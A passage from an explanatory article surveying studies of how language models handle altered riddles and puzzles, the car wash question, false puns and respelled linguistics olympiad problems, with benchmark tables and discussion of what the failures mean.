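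The experiment can't distinguish a model that overlooked the change from one that assumed it was a mistake. A person could say, "You probably mean the one where he leaves on Sunday", but the prompt required one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, and the grader marked responses with two answers as wrong.

Fascendini and colleagues discuss a related objection, that expecting a trick is rational because nearly every question that looks like a riddle has one. They reply that, whether we call this pattern matching or rational inference from surface features, the models didn't check if the content called for a trick. This reply is convincing when the wording makes the answer clear. One altered riddle asks which is largest, "a tiny triangle, a medium circle, or a large rectangle", and no experience with riddles should outweigh the word "large". The reply is weaker against the misquotation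 objection, because a solver who suspects a misquotation has already compared the content with the original.

### Logic puzzles made easy

Two earlier studies altered logic puzzles in a similar way. For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles. In one original, three ants sit at the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random to walk along the edges. They avoid a collision only if they all go the same way, which happens in two of the eight possible combinations, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the chance is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4.

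In one of these responses, the model explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". This is the misquotation reading, and it seems reasonable, because nobody picks one given direction at random. But it doesn't explain another error. In a well-known puzzle, a condemned man can safely choose the room of lions that haven't eaten for three years, because they must be dead. The variant changes this to three days. A model used the new number but still chose the lions, falsely claiming that they can't survive three days without food or water.

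In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) turned 97 familiar puzzles into trivial versions they call "unpuzzles". In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour.

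The chameleons can never all be the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to share a colour, the other two counts must both be zero, so the difference between them must be zero. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4. None is a multiple of three, so none can reach zero.

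The unpuzzle changes 13 to 15, so the 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons can meet in pairs and all turn maroon. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 correctly answered yes, but it adapted the original puzzle's argument about remainders and never mentioned the obvious pairing. Malek and colleagues count this as a correct answer with a faulty solution. o1 used the new numbers in its calculation, so it doesn't appear to have treated the change as a misprint.

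All ten models in the main test did worse on the unpuzzles than on the much harder originals. The gap ranged from 13 points for o3 (88% on the originals and 74% on the unpuzzles) to 62 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro (79% and 18%). Human annotators found that 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and 38 of o1's included material from the original puzzle that didn't belong there. In 31 cases for GPT-4o and 22 for o1, the model gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to that of the original puzzle.

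### The same easy puzzle in new words

A model might fail an unpuzzle because the familiar wording misleads it, or because it can't solve the easy problem. To separate these explanations, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with a different setting but the same logic. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever two fans of different teams meet, they both switch to the third team.

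| Model | Originals | Unpuzzles | Unpuzzles in new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

Every model improved by 5 to 19 points, so the resemblance to the original caused some of the failures. This is stronger evidence than a gap between originals and unpuzzles, because the two easy versions require the same reasoning.

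The new wording doesn't settle whether solvers take the altered puzzle for a misquotation, however. A solver who thought the second 15 was a typing error would also do better on the version about football fans, because it has no famous original to confuse it with. Familiar wording isn't the whole explanation either. o1 solved 77% of the hard originals but only 59% of the easy problems in new words. The fans still behave just like the chameleons, so a model could recognise the old puzzle from their behaviour alone.

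### What reasoning repairs

Since Fascendini and colleagues tested only quick answers, the other two studies offer the best evidence on whether reasoning helps with altered puzzles. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared three pairs of models, each with a reasoning model and another model from the same company.

| Company | Reasoning model | Altered puzzles solved | Comparison model | Altered puzzles solved |
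|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 60% | GPT-4o | 30% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% |

The reasoning model did better in each pair. OpenAI's o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and missed only three that GPT-4o solved. But the models in each pair differ in more than reasoning, so we can't attribute the whole gain to it. Even the best reasoning model failed on 40% of the variants, and some of those have debatable answers too. In one, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain on a hot day without wetting its fur, and the intended answer is that the dog is bald.

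Instructions helped a little as well. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five small open models to read the problem twice, avoid memorised solutions and check that they had answered the actual question. The models' scores rose by 5 to 10 points.

On the full set of unpuzzles, the four strongest reasoning models scored between 60% and 74%, and the models without reasoning scored between 18% and 49%. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored lower than the ordinary version on all three sets in the table of reworded puzzles, including 17 points lower on the unpuzzles. So extra reasoning steps don't guarantee that a model will account for what has changed. A model can also use them to solve the wrong puzzle, as o1 did with the chameleons.

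### One family, different numbers

Tests can also avoid famous riddles altogether. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) start with a simple problem of their own, in which Alice has some brothers and M sisters, and the question is "How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The number of brothers is irrelevant.

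Nezhurina and colleagues made four versions that differ only in their two numbers, none above seven, and ran each at least 30 times per model and prompt. A solver who has worked out the rule should do equally well on all four. GPT-4 averaged 48%, but it answered one version correctly almost every time and another almost never. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, while most other models scored well below 40%.

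The models could handle the arithmetic, small numbers and family words in the problem. They did well on all four versions when asked how many girls the same family has in total, even though the answer was again M + 1. They also did well when asked how many siblings Alice has, or how many brothers her sister has. The failures appeared when a model had to take the brother's point of view and include Alice among his sisters.

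Misquotation can't explain these results, because nobody would suspect a typing error in one set of small numbers and not in another. But the experiment doesn't identify the surface pattern that made some numbers easier. It also uses only a handful of number combinations, which Nezhurina and colleagues describe as a key limitation.

The problem became public in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, answered nearly all versions of it correctly. But it did badly on a similar unpublished problem with both Alice and Bob in the family. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected contamination and tried to reproduce the pattern by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. The fine-tuned model went from almost no correct answers to nearly perfect scores on most versions of the original, but still failed the problem with Alice and Bob. Training on one template can therefore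 produce the same combination of success and failure, though this doesn't prove that Claude had trained on the problem.

Reasoning models scored higher than ordinary ones, but their scores still varied between versions of the same problem. On three further problems of the same kind, two of them harder, most of the larger open reasoning models averaged between 30% and 60%, while the largest ordinary models stayed under 20%. DeepSeek R1 scored 59% on a version about male and female friends, but its results varied strongly with the numbers used. OpenAI's o1-preview was much steadier, although Nezhurina and colleagues couldn't rule out contamination. One smaller model, trained on R1's written reasoning, scored 94% on a set of difficult mathematics problems but 0.3% on the problem about friends.

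### The car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about someone who wants to wash their car and lives 50 metres from a car wash. Should they walk or drive? They have to drive, because the car has to be there. The four chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking.

This question resembles the many ordinary questions about short trips, for which walking is sensible advice. It doesn't imitate a famous riddle, so a model can't fail it by recalling an old solution or correcting a misquotation.

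Felix Wunderlich of Opper, which sells access to language models, reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 of the models wrongly answered "walk" when asked once. When he asked each model ten more times, five gave the correct answer, "drive", every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok 4. GPT-5 answered "drive" seven times, and 33 models never did. Of 10,000 people who chose between the same two answers online, 71.5% said "drive", a better result than most of the models achieved.

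Reasoning helped some models and not others. Grok 4.1 answered correctly eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the car wash question but the lowest score on the altered riddles, so a model's result on one trick question is a poor predictor of its result on another.

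### Knowing that the car has to be there

Researchers disagree about what the wrong answers mean. Some of the responses that Wunderlich collected make it unlikely that the models lack the knowledge that a car wash needs a car. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking there and then driving the car through, although the car would still be at home.

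On *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers, models averaged 40% in the category with this kind of hidden condition. The paper attributes the errors to models failing to use knowledge they have. Experiments with prompts seem to support this. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a version of the question with a distance of 100 metres, 20 times per prompt. The model was never right without instructions, but it was right 85% of the time when it had to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering. Details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score only to 30%.

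However, the gain depends on the rest of the prompt. In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports 100 correct answers out of 100 with the same four-step instructions alone. When the instructions were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind that companies use in their products, the model gave 0 correct answers out of 20 with one and 6 out of 20 with the other. Only two of those six also mentioned the correct reason, that the car had to be at the car wash.

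In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested the idea of unused knowledge more widely, with 1,145 questions that hide an impossible condition among numbers and practical details. One example is a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to proceed in 55% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 46%. The questions were chosen because they made a model fail, so these rates don't measure how often the models make such mistakes in everyday use.

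When the researchers removed the distracting task and asked about the condition directly, the models could often state it. But they ran this test on cases in which the model had already noticed the problem and gone ahead anyway, so it's hardly surprising that the models knew the relevant fact. The result is weaker evidence about the cases in which a model never mentioned the problem, which made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's responses.

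### When driving is the wrong answer

A correct answer to the car wash question is ambiguous too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model may answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it treats driving as the safer recommendation. Asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card would separate the two, since a model that understands when the car has to be there should answer "walk".

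Li and colleagues built 100 matched pairs on this principle and had people check them. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough for a person to carry. The researchers measured how often a model chose the more demanding option when the hidden condition applied (p_A) and when it didn't (p_R). The difference, S = p_A − p_R, is 1 for a model that always responds to the condition and 0 for one that ignores it. A model that always chose to drive would score 100% on the usual test but have an S of 0.

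| Solver | Demanding option, condition applies | Demanding option, condition removed | Difference (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The human result is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same people's answers to select the pairs. All ten models in the full test chose the demanding option when it was unnecessary more often than they missed a real condition, so they all looked better on ordinary accuracy than on the paired test. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first by accuracy and fourth on the pairs, but its answers changed appropriately in most pairs, so a general preference for caution can't explain most of its success.

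In the same study, the researchers looked more closely at seven open models, for which they could measure the probability of each answer. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and did the same with a coffee shop, where walking is fine if it's close. The distance to the car wash shouldn't matter to a model that understood the condition. But in all seven models, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both destinations. Making the destination a car wash raised the log-odds of driving by a roughly constant amount at every distance. In six of the models, this increase was too small to outweigh a short distance, and they switched to driving to the car wash only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

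The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, always favoured driving, but largely because it favoured walking only weakly even for a coffee shop 10 metres away. In Wunderlich's test, which asked for reasoning with the answer, it answered "drive" only once in ten tries. So even its correct answer seems to depend on how the researcher asks.

The pairs also cast doubt on some of the improvements from prompting. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on a larger set of questions with hidden conditions, but didn't improve its S on the matched pairs. Jo's experiment had no version in which walking was correct, so the instructions may have worked partly by making Claude more inclined to recommend driving. That seems less likely for the 100 correct answers in the follow-up, which all mentioned that the car had to be there.

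None of these tests includes GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so we don't yet know how the strongest models of late 2026 answer the car wash question. A correct answer from them would be weaker evidence than it was in February, because the question and its explanation are now widely available online. Asking about the gift card as well would be more informative, since a model that had only memorised "drive" would get that version wrong.

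## Puns and near-puns

Changing one word can destroy a pun and leave the rest of the sentence intact, so puns suit the same kind of test as the altered riddles. Researchers have written hundreds of sentences that look like puns but aren't, and asked models to tell them from real ones. Several models that recognise over 90% of real puns also accept most of the false ones. Some models do much better when they also have to explain the pun, but puns that depend on sound are harder to explain correctly.

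### Two meanings at once

A homographic pun uses one spelling with two meanings. *A Survey of Pun Generation* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest", where "interest" means both enthusiasm and money earned on savings. A heterographic pun uses a word that brings to mind another with a different spelling but the same or nearly the same sound. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) gives the example "I bought a boat because it was for sail", where "sail" suggests "sale".

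To get either kind of pun, a reader has to hold two meanings in mind and find support for both in the rest of the sentence. Zangari and Marcuzzo illustrate this with "The plot to his story of the pond was quite shallow", where "plot" supports one sense of "shallow" and "pond" supports the other. If "mountain" replaces "pond", "shallow" still has two dictionary meanings, but nothing in the sentence suggests shallow water, so the pun is gone. With a heterographic pun, the reader also has to supply a word that isn't on the page.

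### Detecting, locating and explaining

A test can require a model to say whether a sentence contains a pun, which word makes the pun, or what the two meanings are. For the boat sentence, the answers are "yes", "sail", and an explanation that mentions both sailing and selling. A 2017 competition for pun-reading programs set these as separate tasks. The programs did well at detecting puns, moderately well at locating the punning word, and badly at matching words to their meanings.

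In *A good pun is its own reword*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with eight language models. They used about 1,450 puns from the competition, along with ordinary jokes and proverbs such as "A man's home is his castle". GPT-4 Turbo recognised 99% of the homographic puns but rejected only 63% of the non-puns. When given a definition and six examples, it rejected 76%.

Some answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Gemini Pro rejected 17% of the non-puns in the homographic set when the prompt leaned towards "pun" and 67% when it leaned towards "non-pun".

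The models detected both kinds of pun about equally well but didn't explain them equally well. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 98% of the heterographic puns, but in a sample of 100, only 55 of its explanations named the second word. GPT-4 Turbo's explanations named it in 90% of cases, and human explanations in 97%. A model can therefore detect a pun like the one about the boat without identifying "sale" as the second word.

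### Stock templates

A solver can detect a pun without understanding it by recognising its template. Many English puns begin "Old ... never die" or "Doctor, Doctor". Zangari and Marcuzzo identified six such templates in a corrected version of the 2017 data. In the test set, 173 sentences used one of these templates and 171 of those were puns, so a solver that labelled all 173 as puns would have been right on 99% of them.

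They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on the training part. No pun word or second word appeared in both the training and test parts, but RoBERTa still reached an F1 score of 92.5%. (F1 combines precision, the share of sentences called puns that really are puns, with recall, the share of real puns found.) On two other sets, in which every pun had an altered version without the pun, it scored 64% and 66%, below the 67% that calling every sentence a pun would score. RoBERTa had evidently learned the templates, which occur in both parts of the data.

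To test general models, Zangari and Marcuzzo collected 100 real puns and 100 false ones for each template. One real pun is "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke". In the false version, the comedian's life "became chaotic". The table shows the results for each model's best prompt. The last column follows from the overall accuracy because half of the sentences were real puns.

| Model | Real puns recognised | False puns rejected |
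|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88% | 69% |
| Mistral 3 24B | 88% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92% | 53% |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled | 95% | 52% |

The phrases "Old ... never die", "I used to ... but" and "Doctor, Doctor" misled the models most. "She was only a ...'s daughter, but" misled some models more than others. The name "Tom", usually given to the speaker in one family of English jokes, caused errors in both directions. The models handled sentences beginning "When the" fairly reliably.

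GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it drafted the false sentences before people checked them. Many of the real puns are also on the web, so memorisation may partly explain the first column.

### One word changed

Zangari and Marcuzzo took 200 real puns and replaced the pun word in four ways. One of the originals is "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon". "Dragon" sounds like the unwritten "drag on", and both fit the sentence, since dragons belong in fairy tales and long tales drag on. A correct explanation has to include both expressions, their meanings and the fact that they sound alike.

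When "dragon" is replaced with "wyvern", a dragon-like creature, the correct response is that there is no pun. A wyvern also fits a fairy tale, but the word doesn't sound like anything a long tale might do. One model explained the sentence as a play on "wyvern" and "wizen", which means to shrivel, but the two words don't sound alike and nothing in the sentence is about shrivelling.

The other replacements for "dragon" were the similar-sounding "brag gone", "prolong" (a synonym of "drag on") and the random word "tick". The table gives the share of real puns each model recognised and the share of each kind of false pun it rejected.

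| Model | Real puns | Similar sound ("brag gone") | Synonym of the pun word ("wyvern") | Random word ("tick") | Synonym of the second word ("prolong") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 37% | 58% | 59% |
| Mistral 3 24B | 89% | 37% | 29% | 53% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 23% | 35% | 49% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93% | 19% | 26% | 33% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 11% | 26% | 42% | 35% |
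| DeepSeek R1, distilled | 96% | 10% | 29% | 34% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97% | 12% | 18% | 22% | 25% |

The models rejected between 83% and 99% of randomly generated sentences, so they weren't answering "yes" to everything. They were more likely to answer "yes" when a sentence kept the rest of a real pun, even if a random word had replaced the pun word.

Some of the false puns are debatable, however. One is a question about whether a computer-literate dog's bark would be "worse than his octet". An octet is eight bits, or a byte, so a reader can still work back to "bite" and find the joke. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that the models often repair broken puns this way, much as a solver might take an altered riddle for a misquotation. They scored the models against the intended labels but had no human score on the same sentences, and some of their annotators thought a few of the altered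 sentences might be puns.

The models' explanations suggest that repair accounts for only some of their errors. Five native speakers examined 80 wrong answers from each of three models. In 66 of GPT-4o's 80, at least one of the meanings had no support in the sentence, and in 50 the two words neither looked nor sounded alike. The second count includes some repairs, because "octet" and "bite" don't look or sound alike either, but "wizen" is not a repair.

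### When a model has to explain

Asking a model to name the two words can change whether it judges a text to be a pun. Given a definition and examples but not asked to justify its answer, GPT-4o rejected an average of 23% of false puns across the four kinds. When it also had to name the words, it rejected 47%, while its score on the real puns fell only from 97% to 93%. On the larger 2017 set, the same change lowered its recall from 92% to 79%. Mistral rejected fewer false puns when it had to name the words, so the method doesn't work for every model.

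In *I See What You Did There*, Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in newer models. The puns in their study combine a picture with a caption. In one, two pears hold hands above the words "We make a great pear". A false version shows apples instead, which removes the link to "pair". The table covers the sound-based puns. In each cell, the first figure is the share of real puns accepted and the second is the share of false ones rejected.

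| Model | Only asked if it is a pun | Also names the words | Also explains the pun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93% / 38% | 89% / 77% | 79% / 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% / 27% | 97% / 25% | 97% / 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% / 13% | 99% / 7% | 97% / 35% |

GPT-5.1 was better at telling real puns from false ones when it had to explain them, and didn't just say "no" more often. When it only had to detect puns, it accepted 93% of the real ones and 62% of the false ones, a gap of 31 percentage points. When it had to explain them, the gap was 70 points. A likely reason is that a model can call a sentence a pun because it resembles one, but has to find a second word to explain the pun. Claude's results show that a model can also invent an explanation.

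The pictures make these scores a little harder to interpret. In some of the false puns, a plain description replaces the pun word, but the picture apparently stays the same. A picture of two pears with a caption about a couple may still bring "pair" to mind, so "yes" could be a reasonable answer.

Newer models also often find puns where there are none. *Puns Lost in Translation* (Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps, 2026) tested whether models could tell if French translations of English puns still contained wordplay. Translating "A skier retired because he was going downhill" literally loses the joke. A human translator instead wrote that the skier couldn't *remonter la pente*, which means both to climb back up the slope and to recover from hardship. In a sample of machine translations, human annotators found wordplay in 44%, GPT-5.1 in 64% and Gemini 3 Flash in 83%. GPT-5.1 correctly identified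 about 55% of the translations without wordplay, and Gemini 25%.

The cause may be different here. Ermakova and colleagues suggest that the models were agreeing with what the question seemed to imply, or that they assumed a translated pun must still be a pun. Models from late 2025 still showed the tendency. These two studies include the newest models that researchers have tested on false puns, so it is not yet known how GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 would do.

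### Words that sound alike

A model trained on text learns what "sail" means from the words around it, but the word's usual contexts don't show that it sounds like "sale". Spelling is an unreliable guide to pronunciation, since "tough" and "though" look similar but sound different, and tokenisation often hides the spelling from the model. The model can still learn about pronunciation indirectly, from rhymes, dictionary entries and puns in its training text.

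This kind of knowledge matters most when the model has to produce the missing word. In the picture test, GPT-5.1's explanations named the word in the caption for every sound-based pun it recognised, and the missing word for 89% of them. For Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model, the figures were 90% and 41%. Homographic puns showed no such gap, because both meanings belong to the word in the caption.

Su, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Words at Play*, tested models that accept speech. Their 4,434 recordings include synthetic readings of the 2017 puns, clips from a live pun competition in Texas and new readings by volunteers. To compare the models with people, they had three volunteers and the models work through 60 recordings for each task. In the last three rows of the table, the solver already knew which word was the pun.

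| Task | People | GPT-4o Audio | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the pun | 77% | 73% | 82% |
| Name the pun word | 60% | 47% | 42% |
| Find a second word with the same sound | 90% | 78% | 82% |
| Find a second word with a similar sound | 78% | 53% | 52% |
| Give both meanings of a single word | 73% | 53% | 53% |

With only 60 recordings and three people, only the larger differences are meaningful. The models matched people at detection but scored 20 to 27 points lower in the last two rows. Both models and people did better at supplying a word that sounds exactly the same than one that sounds similar, probably because there are fewer candidates. Few English words have an exact homophone, while a four-letter word has about ten similar-sounding words.

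Some wrong answers match the punning word in meaning but not in sound. For "George Westinghouse was a refrigerator magnate", one model gave "entrepreneur" instead of "magnet" as the word that "magnate" plays on. "Entrepreneur" is close in meaning to "magnate", so we'd expect this kind of answer from a solver that relies on association.

Hearing the puns didn't help the strongest models. On the recordings of real speakers, GPT-4o named the pun word in 50% of cases from audio and 93% from a written transcript. It also found more of the similar-sounding second words from text (75%, compared with 61% from audio). Su, Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference in locating puns to errors in transcribing speech. Spelling probably also makes some puns easier to spot. In writing, "peace" stands out in a sentence about a missing puzzle piece, but a listener may hear "piece" and notice nothing odd.

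By contrast, the small model MiniCPM found more of the similar-sounding words from audio (44%) than from text (34%), so sound may help a model that has learned little about pronunciation from its training text.

### Adding a pronunciation dictionary

If models fail because they don't know which words sound alike, a pronunciation dictionary should help. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PunGraph*, built a network of 46,208 words with links between those that sound similar. The model first suggests a second word without help. The system then compares its sound with that of the pun word, using the formula

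similarity = 1 − d / L

where d is the number of sounds that have to be added, removed or changed to turn one word into the other, and L is the number of sounds in the longer word. In "Dentists don't like a hard day at the orifice", the second word is "office". Removing two of the six sounds in "orifice" gives "office", so the similarity is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. If the model's suggestion scores below 0.6, the system offers it a list of words that do sound similar, about 30 on average for the 2017 puns, and asks it to choose.

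The table gives F1 scores for finding the second word in the 2017 puns and in WebPun, a new collection from pun websites.

| Model | 2017 puns, alone | 2017 puns, with the list | WebPun, alone | WebPun, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 59% | 33% | 43% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 74% | 80% | 68% | 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74% | 83% | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | – | 88% | – |

The smallest model gained the most, which fits the idea that it lacked knowledge of pronunciation. For homographic puns, the system provided dictionary definitions instead, and the three models gained less than three points on the 2017 set.

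The gains may be overstated, though. The paper describes giving the list only after incorrect first answers. If the answer key determined which answers were incorrect, a second attempt could only raise the score, and a system facing a new pun would have no answer key. A fairer test would offer the list whenever the sounds didn't match, whether or not the first answer was right.

Many puns also remained unsolved even with the list. When Qwen 2.5 7B still failed on a sound-based pun, the right word was missing from the list in only 19% of cases. More often, the word was on the list but the model chose another.

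## Linguistics olympiad problems in unfamiliar languages

A linguistics olympiad problem provides a few sentences in an unfamiliar language, with translations. The solver works out the vocabulary and grammar from these examples and then translates new sentences. Rebuses, crosswords and puns, by contrast, depend on words the solver already knows. In 2025, the best models got about half the answers right when researchers disguised the languages. In 2026, one model earned a gold-medal score on problems the organisers had kept secret.

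*The Linguistics Olympiads* (2026) traces these contests to one that Alfred Zhurinski started in the Soviet Union in 1965. The International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL), for secondary school students, began in 2003. Many countries also hold their own contests. Researchers often use past problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad (UKLO).

*From Rosetta to Match-Up* (Majmudar, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two most common formats. In a Rosetta Stone problem, most of the examples come with their translations. In a Match-Up problem, the translations are jumbled and the solver has to pair them with the originals. Rosetta Stone problems make up 45% of UKLO problems, and Match-Up problems make up 28%.

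### A miniature problem

Here is a small Rosetta Stone problem in an invented language. The task is to translate "The children hear the dog."

| | Invented language | English |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pako sela tomi | The dog sees the bird. |
| 2 | upako sela runa | The child saw the bird. |
| 3 | pako tomike runa | The child sees the dogs. |
| 4 | ulidu runa selake | The birds heard the child. |

A solver could reason as follows:

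1. Sentences 1 and 3 both contain *pako*, and both translations contain "sees". One has *tomi* and "dog", the other *tomike* and "dogs". So *pako* means "sees", *tomi* means "dog", and *-ke* may mark the plural.
2. The word left over in sentence 1, *sela*, must mean "bird". In sentence 3, *runa* must mean "child".
3. Sentence 2 has *upako* where the English has "saw", so *u-* marks the past.
4. In sentence 4, *runa* is "child" and *selake* is "birds", which leaves *ulidu* for "heard". The birds are the subject here, while the dogs in sentence 3 are the object, so *-ke* marks the plural in both positions.
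5. The verb always comes first, then the object, then the subject.

The solver removes *u-* from *ulidu* to get "hear" and adds *-ke* to *runa* to get "children". Putting the words in the right order gives *lidu tomi runake*.

Neither *lidu* nor *runake* appears in the examples, so the solver can't copy the answer. Keeping the nouns in their English order would give *lidu runake tomi*, which means "The dog hears the children."

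In Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua, the plural "your" is *mana*, and it goes inside the noun, so *kahma* ("iguana") becomes *kahmanama*. *UNVEILING* (2025) found that models did worse on languages with complex words like this and better on languages that resemble English. Marking the boundaries between the parts of words helped, plausibly because a model's tokens don't necessarily begin and end where the meaningful parts do.

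### When the model already knows the language

Problem-setters choose obscure languages so that no contestant has an advantage. But a large model has trained on far more text than any student has read, possibly including some in the problem's language. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?*, by Majmudar and Filatova, suggests that this exposure might matter. In its tests, models such as OpenAI's o1 beat people on most types of problem, but not on those about writing systems or little-studied languages.

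LINGOLY, a 2024 set of UKLO problems, includes a check in which the model receives the questions without the example sentences, so any correct answers must come from guessing or from what it already knows. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated this check with GPT-4o, which got 8% of the answers right, and Llama 3.3 70B, which got 5%. Some of these were probably guesses at numbers or yes-or-no questions, but GPT-4o also correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh.

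The scores without examples probably understate how much knowing a language helps. A model might know too little Finnish to translate a sentence unaided, but enough to choose between two rules after seeing some examples. Khouja and colleagues therefore kept the examples and changed the spelling.

### Respelling a language

LINGOLY-TOO replaces the letters of each language consistently throughout a problem. In the miniature problem, this could turn *pako sela tomi* into *dato mera koni* and the plural ending into *-te*, but the solver would follow the same five steps. For a real language, the new spelling makes remembered words and endings much harder to use.

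The replacements have to preserve relationships between sounds, because some rules depend on them. The Turkish suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*, and *-sız* after *a* or *ı*. The vowels in each pair are pronounced with a similar mouth position, and splitting up the pairs would hide the rule. Khouja and colleagues wrote replacement rules for each of 82 UKLO problems. They also removed the names of the languages but kept the spelling of borrowed words that a solver might need to recognise. Two IOL medallists checked a sample of the altered problems and found that the same reasoning still solved them.

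The test has 6,995 questions, including the originals and up to six respelled versions of each problem. Scored by exact match, the best models got about 59% with the original spelling, but the highest score with the new spellings was 48%, by GPT-5. GPT-5 got 81% on the easiest level and 31% on the hardest. Reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 30% to 44%.

The drop was largest for some widely spoken languages, at 59 percentage points for the Japanese and Finnish problems and 57 for the Italian one. Knowledge of the language is the obvious explanation, but Khouja and colleagues also tested three others:

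- **The models may have memorised the published solutions.** Four models tried five UKLO problems from 2025 that were not yet online, and all four still did worse after respelling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 25% to 15% and o3-mini from 10% to 8%. Memorised solutions therefore can't explain the whole drop, though five problems are a small sample.
- **The new spellings may produce awkward tokens.** Splitting the words into single letters didn't help the one model tested on this. But that model scored under 10% in every condition, and single letters may be just as unfamiliar to it as the awkward tokens.
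- **Respelled problems may be harder for anyone.** In a trial with 172 people and six easy problems, the average score was 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with a new one. This difference is of borderline statistical significance.

On those six problems, the models' average drop was larger than the human drop of 5.7 points, though the paper gives two different figures for it, 8.6 and 12.8. But the reasoning models lost only about as much as people did, even though the participants did not know the languages. For reasoning models, some of the 11-point gap on the full test may therefore come from the strangeness of the new spellings. However, people scored close to chance, so their results are a rough guide at best.

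Khouja and colleagues also scored each model using only its worst result on each question across all the spellings. This lowered GPT-5's score from 48% to 29%. Some of the drop is automatic, since the lowest of several varying scores is always below their average. Still, a solver that had fully worked out the rules should do equally well with every spelling.

### Deleting one example

Researchers can also make part of a problem unsolvable and see whether the model declines to answer it. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) removed one example from each of 53 UKLO problems. Where possible, they chose the only example containing a word needed to answer a question. In a problem about Pali, for instance, they removed the only example with *hoti* ("is"), a word needed for two questions. The researchers told three leading models not to answer if they lacked the necessary information.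 The models rarely declined, and often gave the correct answer anyway.

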